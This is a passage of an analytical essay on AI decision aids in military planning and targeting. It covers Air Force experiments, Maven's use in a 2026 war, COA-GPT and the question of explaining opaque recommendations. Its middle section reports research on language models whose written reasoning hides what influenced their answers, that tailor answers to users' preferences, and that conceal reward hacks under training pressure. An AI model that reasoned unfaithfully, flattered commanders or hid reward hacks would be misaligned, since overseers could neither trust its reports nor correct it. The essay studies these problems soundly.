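Explanations may have played some part. Senior Airman Besner Carranza described the ranked lists in DASH 2 to DefenseScoop, which reports that the software often gave reasons for its rankings and that these reasons made battle managers more confident. The article does not name an explanation method or compare operators who saw reasons with operators who did not. In many of the experiments on civilians, reasons made people more willing to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

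Developers often sat beside the operators during the simulations and rewrote the software on their advice. Captain Steven Mohan compared this to teaching the companies to speak the battle managers' language. People who have spent two weeks finding a tool's faults probably know better than most when to doubt it. They also have more reason to like it, since they helped build it. A headquarters that received the finished product would have neither that knowledge nor a developer nearby to change the software.

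Nguyen's remarks come from a press release by the Air Force, which had little reason to quote a participant who stayed skeptical. Carranza and Mohan spoke to an independent outlet, but two people's views cannot show how operators in general felt. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance, workload and teaming in DASH 2, but the accounts contain no trust scores.

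Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programs, suggested in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* starting with narrow uses, where operators have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and can check them. DASH 3 did nearly the opposite by giving people problems outside their training.

Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft when asked to investigate something, but a satellite might do the job without putting an aircraft in danger. Mucheberger valued software's ability to suggest such options, but also admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' equipment. The software helps most when it proposes something the operator would not have thought of, but the operator is also least able to spot flaws in those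 proposals. An explanation would be most useful in these cases if it gave the operator something to look up, such as when the satellite passes overhead.

### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three functions in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons, and a third added whatever support the attack needed. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that each simulation combined tools from different teams. Ohlund said that the analysis was continuing and that early trends strongly mirrored the previous successes.

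The clearest figure comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, who told Henley in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that the crew could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken the week before. This is close to the gain in DASH 1, and again the crew had practiced in between.

Neither account gives a viability figure for MASH, where one would have been especially useful because errors can compound across its three tools. If each tool is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 73 percent of the time (0.9³). An operator looking at the final course of action would have to go back two steps to discover that the first tool was wrong about the target. The Air Force asked operators to act as "expert evaluators" and look for weaknesses in the software's logic, so the same people used the tools,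 judged them and helped improve them.

Another DASH experiment followed in July 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH experiment* describes software that measured each run as it happened, with and without the companies' tools, but gives no accuracy results. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement partway through. Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more like a commander's real choices, where the difficulty lies in deciding what to give up, so the percentage of viable plans will be a less useful measure.

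### Maven in the war with Iran

None of the DASH tools of 2025 was ready for use, but American headquarters already rely on another decision aid, the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven gathers intelligence and other data and helps staffs find and process targets. In a video described by ABC 17 News, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, shows it identifying potential targets and moving them into a workflow for leaders to consider. Maven therefore recommends what to strike, which is only one part of a course of action.

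Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the spread of Maven. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, without much success. By 2022, 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every combatant command had licenses by early 2026. Needing so few staff is impressive, but it also removes many of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

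Central Command used Maven with Anthropic's language model, Claude, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They put the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write more cautiously that news stories and Central Command's own statements suggest AI tools made the pace possible. In a clip broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

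A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each could have received more attention than that because many people can review targets at once. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. A team of 20 on the same shifts could give each target about 14 minutes if its members did nothing else. Officers may also have studied some of the targets before the war. Careful review was therefore possible at that speed, but whether it happened depends on how many people Central Command assigned to it, and that number is not in these accounts.

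Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. If someone approved a strike without time to look at the evidence, the AI would formally count as support, though it would have made most of the decision. Kane and Chaudhry worry about this kind of deference because language models' recommendations are so articulate, with precise coordinates and an order of priority.

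Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) listed questions for lawmakers to ask defense officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards for civilians. It would help a great deal to know how long reviewers spent on each recommendation and what share they rejected.

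## Are the reasons a language model writes for its plan its real reasons?

A large language model can give a staff a plan and explain, in the staff's own vocabulary, why it should work. An agent trained by deep reinforcement learning could not do this. The explanation may be correct and useful, but experiments show that models' written reasoning often leaves out something that changed their answer.

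### COA-GPT

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe an early system of this kind, which they built at the US Army Research Laboratory on OpenAI's GPT-4. They did not train the model for planning. They gave it written instructions and short extracts from doctrine, such as a list of the forms of maneuver. The system works in five steps:

1. The commander supplies the mission and terrain as text, with a list of every friendly and enemy unit and its position. In one version the commander also supplies a map image.
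2. The model writes one or more courses of action. Each has a name, an overview of the strategy and one order for every friendly unit. An order sends the unit either to a point on the map or after a particular enemy.
3. Software draws the orders as arrows on a map and shows them beside the overview.
4. The commander types changes in ordinary English, and the model rewrites the plan.
5. Once the commander approves a plan, the software plays it several times in a simulation and reports the score and the losses.

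COA-GPT's instructions require the model to explain in the overview why its plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five tests an Army staff uses to reject plans. The model only has to explain why the plan passes, so it would probably argue that a bad plan is feasible too.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit across a bridge, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back across. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and played each plan ten times.

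Without any feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than every reinforcement-learning agent it was compared with. The version that was also given a map matched those agents before feedback and beat them after it. The best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert. The leading reinforcement-learning method needed 112,000 simulated battles to train, while COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds and could handle new terrain or forces without retraining.

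COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. The researchers suggest that this was because each unit followed a single order from start to finish, whereas the human and the other agents could react throughout. The enemy was easy to fight because most of its units moved to fixed positions and stayed there. The researchers gave the same two prepared comments on every plan, one of which told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The improvement after feedback therefore shows that the model could turn the researchers' good advice into orders.

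The simulation used only the orders. Nobody scored the overviews, so a plan could do well for reasons that its overview never mentioned.

Gallitelli, the Italian major who warned about Vietnam-era body counts, sees the same problem in COA-GPT's scoring, because one enemy loss cancels one friendly loss. Leaving the bridges aside, a plan that destroys 12 enemy units and loses 10 earns 20 points, the same as a plan that destroys two and loses none. Gallitelli also objects that the system starts with the exact position of every unit and that nothing goes wrong by accident, so its figures can give a commander a false sense of objectivity. The article proposes a "COA-GPT 2.0" that would attach confidence estimates and ranges of risk to its plans and revise orders during the battle.

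These are mostly objections to the simulation and the score. The language model never trained on either, so Gallitelli's worry about plans that are perfect only in the simulator applies more to the reinforcement-learning agents. But the objection about positions also matters for the written reasons, because if the list of enemy units is wrong, the overview will justify a plan that doesn't fit the actual enemy forces.

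### Newer models and what they leave out

Later work has addressed some of these weaknesses. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) describes a system that generates enemy responses to a plan. Across 50 scenarios, it scores plans against a checklist drawn from doctrine and plays them out in a simple mathematical wargame. Its designers deliberately limited both checks.

The most informative recent test covers mission analysis, the step before a staff develops courses of action. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 language models packets of ten to twelve invented staff documents and asked for a brief of up to 3,000 words. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten scenarios, and another language model graded the briefs against them. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of the requirements. The 16 models in the main comparison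 met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that called for a judgment that wasn't in any document.

About 60 percent of the unmet requirements were omissions, fewer than 2 percent involved a wrong or unsupported statement, and the researchers' software could not classify another 28 percent. For example, one brief by Claude Opus 5 listed a hostile regime's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of its killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the point of the operation. The briefs also contained three to five of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

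No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so a human staff might also have scored 62 percent or less. The length limit accounts for some of the omissions, since scores rose when it was removed. Even so, an officer who checked one of these briefs line by line would find fairly little to correct and could easily conclude that the analysis was complete.

### Justifications and causes

A justification is a set of claims that would support the plan if they were true, while the cause of a recommendation is whatever in the model's input or training produced it. Suppose the documents for the river crossing include a remark that the brigade commander likes to attack by road. The model recommends going north and writes that the paved road is fast, which is true and a decent argument. But if deleting the remark would have changed the recommendation to south, the remark was a cause, and the model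 has given the battalion its superior's preference as if it were an analysis of terrain.

Many current models write out their working before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. It looks like a record of causes, but the model could leave the remark out of this text too. Researchers test for such omissions by planting a cause themselves:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
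2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they treat the hint as a cause.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could sway a model without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that an account is honest.

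Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, at 35.5 percent. If planning software behaves similarly, it might stick to its first plan after new reports arrive and give new reasons for it. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of grading the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

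A commander would normally read the finished answer, not thousands of words of working. In the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where the model gave the wrong answer that a hint pointed to, and searched both the working and the finished answer for words related to the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Working mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
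| **Working omits the hint** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the evidence was in the working but not in the answer. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint. A word search is crude, because an answer can mention a professor's opinion without disclosing that the opinion influenced it. Some models may also have made the same mistake without the hint, in which case there was no influence to disclose. Still, the result is a good reason for a headquarters to insist on access to the working.

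### Telling commanders what they want to hear

Choosing between two workable routes is partly a matter of judgment, unlike answering a multiple-choice question that has a right answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a judgment of this kind. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with clues to the user's own leanings. Some clues stated the user's preference directly, and others left the model to infer it. The clues appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, as if the model had looked up the user's emails or notes.

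The researchers then counted how often the reasoning behind answers that matched the user's preference recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded it less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The first gap ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

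Planning software that searches a headquarters' files would find the commander's preferences in old orders and emails. The staff could not tell from a model's written reasons whether the model had followed the Army's rule against tailoring a wargame to the commander's wishes.

Training can make the problem worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of the model's reward hacks (shortcuts to a high reward) that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A contractor who trained a planning model to stop giving embarrassing reasons might get the same result.

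However, written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, according to two 2025 studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A model does not need written steps to follow a professor's hint or a commander's preference, but it might well need them to work out a timetable for four companies and one bridge. Its written reasoning is therefore probably more trustworthy about the timetable than about why it favored the north. But the written steps can be incomplete even for calculation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that adding meaningless filler text raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on one task from 45.8 to 57.0 percent, so the model must have done some useful computation that it did not write down.

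### Trust as "fit"

A headquarters that ignored the written reasons would have to judge the model by its recommendations alone. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that this kind of test, which developers use for software that identifies vehicles, does not work for planning. An operator can, at least in principle, find out whether the software identified a vehicle correctly, and developers can retrain it if it was wrong. Nobody can know in advance whether a plan is right, and the result may not settle the question, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a coincidence in the data can succeed.

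Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. For mysteries, Pfaff would replace reliability with "fit", meaning how well the whole team of people and machines copes with its environment. At every planning cycle, commanders would ask whether the system presents the relevant information clearly, whether its explanations are plausible and guide action, and whether it revises them in response to feedback.

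The argument is persuasive about enemy intent, but a plan also contains many puzzles, such as marching times, and a staff can count how often a model got those right in the last 20 exercises. Plausibility is a weak test for language models, which can write a plausible explanation for almost any plan. The question about feedback is more useful, because a staff can answer it by watching what the model does when a scout's report contradicts its first explanation. Pfaff offers no way to score fit, so two officers could disagree about whether the same system fits.

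### What a staff can still use

A model's rationale for a plan can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached the plan. Staff can still check the timings, assumptions and risks in it, for example by measuring a road or sending scouts to a ridge.

The same is true of the purposes in an order. If the model writes that a company should hold the ford to stop reinforcements, and the commander agrees, stopping reinforcements becomes the commander's purpose, regardless of what made the model put a company there.

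Checking the model's written rationale will not reveal what it omits, and omissions were the most common failure in MA-Bench. A staff can partly guard against this by writing its own list of assumptions and risks before reading the model's. A checked rationale also gives little idea of what the model would recommend if the situation changed, because that depends on what actually caused its recommendation.

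Officers can look for the causes of a plan with a version of the hint test, by deleting the remark about the brigade commander's preference and asking for the plan again. COA-GPT produced different plans from the same mission, so one repetition would prove little. But if the model chose north in nine runs out of ten with the remark and three out of ten without it, and the remark never appeared in its rationales, the officers would have found an unstated cause of the choice. They could test the model's stated reasons in the same way, for example by doubling the length of the paved road.

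## Should a commander act on a strong recommendation that no one can explain?

Suppose the staff at the river runs tests like these and still cannot tell why the program recommends the northern road. Nobody has found a mistake in the plan, and the program has beaten the staff in most of the exercises both have planned. Whether the commander should go north depends on how far that record applies to this battle, how much harm a mistake would do, and which parts of the plan the law requires a person to check. A commander can sometimes justify choosing a road without an explanation, but would find it very hard to justify widening a war without one.

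### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still cannot fully explain why lithium steadies patients' moods. They prescribed both because patients got better. Defenders of unexplained medical AI argue that doctors should likewise accept a program with proven accuracy.

People who favor acting on unexplained recommendations also argue that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. If doctors choose a less accurate program because it is easier to understand, and it misses more disease, more patients die. By the same reasoning, if the planning program's attacks really lose fewer soldiers than the staff's, an officer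 who rejects them for lack of reasons is responsible for the extra deaths.

The medical argument has conditions that a headquarters could easily forget. Its defenders want hospitals to use a program only for tasks it has been tested on, to compare it with existing care, and to keep auditing it. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A planning program that leaves the decision to a commander is closer to what the review would allow.

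A well-known neural network for pneumonia shows why it matters what task a model was tested on. The network predicted deaths more accurately than simpler models, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the ratings to decide who needed intensive care could have killed some of them. Critics of black-box models conclude that doctors need a model they can read. Defenders reply that the network correctly predicted risk under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision.

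A planning program could make the same kind of error. If past staffs always shelled a ridge before sending troops below it, the program might learn that roads under ridges are fairly safe. Its forecasts would be accurate for attacks planned the usual way but dangerously wrong for a plan that saved the shells for later.

### Does a military record transfer?

Drug trials are informative because the next patient resembles the patients in the trial. Researchers assign the drug at random to hundreds or thousands of people with the same disease, so luck and differences between patients mostly cancel out. An army cannot test a plan for attacking across a river this way, because it cannot repeat the attack a thousand times with similar battalions at similar rivers.

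Even 50 comparable battles would leave a lot of doubt about how often the program's plans succeed. If they succeeded in 45 of the battles, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true success rate would run from about 79 to 96 percent. Exercises and simulations can supply more cases, but then the commander has to assume that real battles resemble them.

The enemy also changes. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that training data can quickly stop being representative once fighting starts, because each side tries to act in ways the other did not expect. Unlike bacteria, which also change as they become resistant to drugs, an enemy could study a particular piece of software for weaknesses, as the program that beat KataGo effectively did.

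Despite these differences, the medical analogy partly holds. Engineers have driven enough heavy vehicles over military bridges to trust the load tables, and a record of predicting marching times accurately probably carries over from one river to another. A record of predicting what the enemy will do carries over least well.

The shortage of comparable battles is a reason to doubt an officer's hunch too. It is also a reason to assume that the program will succeed less often in battle than in exercises, but it does not show that the staff's plan is better.

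### Plans that outrun their explanations

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, expect the problem to get worse as programs improve (Hill and Blair, 2025). They argue that commanders will find more creative machine strategies harder to understand, because the program found them by ignoring the habits and examples that people reason with. An explanation simple enough to follow might have little to do with how the program chose its strategy. An enemy who does not wait for explanations could also act sooner. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in which leaders slowed down to question an AI system's logic.

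Their historical example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863. General Ulysses S. Grant marched a Union army deep into Confederate territory without a secure supply line, against the military thinking of the time. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected disaster but carried out his part of the plan, and Vicksburg fell.

The Vicksburg example is weaker than it looks. Sherman objected that the enemy would gladly have maneuvered for a year to get Grant into such a position, which shows that he understood the plan but disagreed about the risk. He could also have asked Grant what would happen if the army ran short of food. The campaign is famous because it worked, so to judge whether officers should follow plans that look reckless, one would also have to count the ones that failed.

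Some excellent plans will probably be hard to explain. But AlphaGo's surprising moves included a plain mistake as well as the strong move 37, so a commander who is baffled by a plan can infer very little from that about whether it is good.

### Is the black box necessary?

A commander would not face this choice if a program whose reasoning people could follow planned equally well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy must come at the expense of interpretability. When the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of past crimes, simple models often do about as well as complex ones.

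Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 percent of one another on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained much more by reading their models to find and fix problems in the data.

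Rudin also points out that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to adjust for it without knowing how the program weighed everything else. A commander could face the same difficulty. Suppose a scout reports at 2200 that trucks have been climbing the ridge. The commander needs to know whether the program's recommendation already accounts for a strong enemy there, which a readable model would quickly show. Marking down the northern plan counts the same danger twice if the recommendation already includes it, but ignoring the report could be fatal if it does not.

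These examples concern predictions about individual people and cables, whereas a plan is a sequence of moves against an opponent. Nobody has written a short list of rules that plays Go as well as AlphaGo. Rudin accepts that some fields might require a black box, but she had not yet found one in her work in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. A headquarters could reasonably require the vendor to prove that no readable program performs nearly as well as the black box on the same exercises.

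### What asking for reasons costs

If the black box really is better, demanding reasons has a drawback, and a simple model shows how large it might be. Suppose the program's plan succeeds with probability p, and the staff's fallback plan with probability q = 0.6. A commander can accept every recommendation or ask for reasons and reject the plans whose reasons are unconvincing. Suppose that asking leads the commander to reject half of the plans that would fail and a tenth of those that would succeed.

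The model assumes that the commander replaces every rejected plan with the fallback, and that the fallback's chance of success is the same whether the rejected plan was good or bad. It also assumes that asking takes no time. The change in the overall success rate is then

0.5(1 − p)q − 0.1p(1 − q) = 0.3 − 0.34p

where 0.5(1 − p)q is the gain from replacing bad plans and 0.1p(1 − q) is the loss from replacing good ones.

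| Program's success rate (p) | Accept everything | Ask for reasons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.927 | −0.023 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.894 | −0.006 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.828 | +0.028 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.762 | +0.062 |

The break-even point is 0.3 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.88. Above it, the commander does better by accepting everything.

Asking for reasons lowers the chance of success by only four percentage points even if the program is perfect, and raises it by six if the program is right 70 percent of the time. A commander who thinks the program's true rate is equally likely to be 90 or 70 percent should use the average, 80 percent, and ask. Many commanders will be in that position because military records transfer so badly.

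The break-even point moves a good deal when the assumptions change, one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| The fallback succeeds 80 percent of the time | 0.95 |
| The fallback succeeds only 40 percent of the time when the program's plan is bad, but still 60 percent overall | 0.85 |
| Asking exposes a fifth of the bad plans instead of half | 0.75 |
| Asking takes time, which lowers overall success by 0.03 | 0.79 |
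| A failed machine plan also does damage equal to the value of a success | 0.95 |

The assumption that asking for reasons exposes half of the bad plans may be the most optimistic. In many of the experiments with civilians, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice. If the reasons didn't help the commander tell good plans from bad, and led him or her to reject a tenth of the good plans and a tenth of the bad ones, asking would do harm whenever the program's plans were better than the fallback.

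Any other check on a plan works the same way. It raises the success rate if the share of bad plans it rejects, divided by the share of good plans it rejects, is greater than

p(1 − q) ÷ q(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, this is 6, so a check must reject bad plans at more than six times the rate at which it rejects good ones. Asking for reasons falls just short, because it rejects bad plans at only five times the rate. At p = 0.7 and the same q, the figure is about 1.6, so even a fairly crude check is worth using.

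### What the law requires a person to verify

The model evaluates a plan by its chance of victory, but a commander also has legal duties that a high success rate does not fulfill. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military. Wolf (2025) notes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that this duty is probably also customary law, which would bind states that have not joined the treaty.

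The article requires verifying the target and does not mention explaining software. If the plan involves shelling a farmhouse on the ridge, the commander needs evidence that the enemy is using the farmhouse, such as a drone picture or a scout's report. The commander may not then need to know how the program selected the northern road. The program's record of winning battles can't replace that evidence, because a plan that succeeds in taking the crossing can still kill civilians.

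Wolf argues that some precautions should come before an operator sees a recommendation. Officers can reduce the risk of attacking civilians when they decide which groups count as lawful targets or choose the features that software will use to classify people as targets. An explanation of each output is therefore only one possible safeguard, and it comes after these decisions have been made.

The law also forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for this, so a commander has to judge what the advantage is worth, and cannot do so if the only stated advantage is that a program scored the plan highly. The ICRC insists that people make these judgments, and warns against an officer becoming a "human rubber stamp" who approves an attack solely on a program's output.

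Explanations can also create a legal problem if they make a system less accurate, since a less accurate system may hit more civilians. According to the Asser Institute (2024), the lawyers Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers use the existing law of war to derive a guideline for weighing explainability against performance in weapons.

### Responsibility and the right to object

A commander who uses an unexplained plan is arguably responsible for choosing to rely on it, though some critics fear that nobody can fairly answer for a plan that nobody understands. A comparison with combat dogs in Wood (2024), *Explainable AI in the military domain*, supports holding the commander responsible. A handler cannot look into a dog's mind, but it is reasonable to hold the handler responsible if the dog attacks the wrong person, because the handler is supposed to know when the dog is likely to misbehave.

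This answers the worry about blame better than the worry about objections. A company commander who has to lead the attack up the road may have information that the program lacks. To object usefully, that officer needs a claim to dispute, such as "the enemy has one company on the ridge". If headquarters can reply only that the program is usually right, the officer can't use local knowledge to challenge the recommendation, and headquarters loses information it needs.

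The ICRC recommends that developers let users challenge a system's output by showing how inputs affect outputs, how much weight the system gives to its data and how recent those data are. This recommendation is not legally binding. The ICRC takes a much stricter position on autonomous weapons and wants a treaty to ban those whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. The difference is reasonable because a commander can still reject a recommended plan but may be unable to stop an autonomous weapon that is already over its target.

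### Does a commander need explanations at all?

Wood doubts that explanations are much use to the people who deploy military AI, as opposed to the engineers who fix it. Short explanations leave out subtle factors that matter, and soldiers in combat have little time for long ones. A headquarters might also treat explainability as just a formal requirement to meet and let poorly trained people use the system. Wood thinks users need to be able to predict what a system will do in a given situation, which they learn by working with it.

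The article's best example is Wood's dog, Buddy, who sniffs in six different ways, including one for food he suspects is there and another for food he has found. Wood can tell the sniffs apart, but a written description would not help a stranger much, because the stranger does not know how Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist who understood dogs in general would probably predict Buddy's behavior less well than Wood does.

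Staff officers could get to know a planning program in this way, much as Go players got to know theirs. But a dog handler sees the same behavior many times a day and learns at once whether a guess about it was right. Familiarity also helps least with the plans that Hill and Blair have in mind, because those plans surprise everyone, including the officers who know the program.

A good record may also be based on the wrong measure. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's distinction between performance trust, which is about being capable and reliable, and moral trust, which is about being sincere and ethical. A targeting system can reliably hit enemy vehicles without checking whether civilians are nearby. A commander who hears that a program succeeds 90 percent of the time should ask what its developers counted as success.

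In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) start from a stricter rule that commanders should not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters. They treat judgment as a resource that runs down with fatigue and overload. In their example, a commander can manage the present threat but would lose control if the enemy opened another front. Simpler software is not enough, and everyone who could help is just as busy. The commander may then give an opaque system a limited task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to save judgment for harder decisions.

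Their advice fits missile defense better than planning, because a commander who is too tired to plan is also too tired to check a strange plan. Nobody can measure how much fatigue has impaired an officer's judgment, and exhausted people are poor judges of their own exhaustion. It would be safer to decide during a quiet week which tasks the program may take over and under what conditions.

### Substitutes for an explanation

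If the commander cannot get a trustworthy explanation, other checks can do part of its job.

In independent wargaming, officers who did not choose the plan test it outside the vendor's simulator. They look for specific failures, so they will probably reject few good plans. If they caught only 30 percent of the bad plans and rejected 3 percent of the good ones, wargaming would raise the success rate slightly even at p = 0.9, where asking for reasons lowered it.

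A red team tries to defeat the plan as a clever enemy would. It could also spend months attacking the program, looking for situations that cause it to recommend bad plans. Most of this work has to happen in peacetime, because a red team with only an hour before the attack can find an exposed flank but not a hidden weakness in the program. The headquarters must also keep the results secret.

Hill and Blair want several independently built programs to analyze the same problem. They take the idea from field artillery, where a mission proceeds only if separate calculations of the firing data match. If the programs agree, the commander can act, and if they disagree, people investigate.

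Suppose two programs choose between north and south, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will be right in 94 percent of the cases where they agree. If a false report about the enemy misleads them both a tenth of the time, and only their other errors are independent, that figure falls to about 86 percent, even though each program is still right 80 percent of the time overall. The artillery check has the same limit, since two perfect calculations will both direct fire to the wrong place if the observer reported the wrong location. A brilliant plan that only one program was good enough to find would also fail the test, though such plans are the reason Hill and Blair want commanders to follow machines they cannot understand.

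The developer states the program's limits of use by listing the conditions in which people have tested it, such as the width of the river, the size of the enemy force and the age of the reports. The ICRC recommends confining a system to the tasks and contexts in which it has passed rigorous tests, and telling users if those tests took place only in simulation. Wood and Rebera suggest limits on time and area. An officer can check such limits in minutes, but the check will not reveal that the enemy changed tactics yesterday.

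The battalion could start with a reversible step by sending scouts up the northern road and holding its main force at the fork until 0200. Suppose the program's plan succeeds 70 percent of the time, the scouts detect 60 percent of the failures in time for the battalion to switch to the southern route, and that route then works half the time because the battalion is late. Overall success rises from 70 to 79 percent, compared with 76 percent from asking for reasons. This assumes that the scouts never raise a false alarm and that the enemy doesn't notice them. If either assumption is wrong, the gain could disappear.

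### Choosing a road and widening a war

A substitute that is useful at the river can be almost worthless in a crisis between governments. Suppose a neighboring country has massed troops but not yet attacked, and a program recommends bombing radars inside that country and predicts that its government will back down.

| Substitute | Choosing a road to the river | Bombing the neighbor's radars |
|---|---|---|
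| Independent wargame | Good for timings, ammunition and likely enemy moves | Useful for finding bad outcomes, but cannot show how likely they are |
| Red team | Good for exposed flanks and possible ambushes | Good for showing how the other government might misread the attack |
| Agreement between programs | Some help, if their data differ | Little help, since all may share the same guess about foreign leaders |
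| Stated limits of use | Good, if the program has passed tests on similar ground | Good mainly as a reason not to use the program |
| Reversible first step | Good, until the main force is under fire | Possible with a private warning, but not with a bomb |

In the road example, the commander could reasonably go north if the program has a good record on similar ground, the staff have wargamed the plan and found no serious fault, someone has verified the targets, and the battalion can still turn back. If the southern plan is nearly as good, the commander gives up little by choosing it. A commander with ten minutes and a poor fallback has more reason to accept the program's plan than one with a day and a good fallback.

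The radar strike meets almost none of these conditions. There have been too few similar crises to estimate p, and a mistake could start a war. If one failure did as much harm as ten successes did good, the program would have to be right more than 99 percent of the time for accepting its recommendations without asking for reasons to be the better choice under the model, and no record of real crises could establish that it was. The ICRC warns that faster decisions raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and it would keep these systems out of nuclear command and control.

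A government also needs reasons so that it can explain an escalation to others, which no wargame can do for it. If it uses force in self-defense, it has to report this to the UN Security Council, persuade its allies, and make the other side understand what would end the attacks. It could not do any of this by citing a program's score. Officials can try to build their own case for a suggestion that seems promising, but they should not bomb the radars if they cannot build one.
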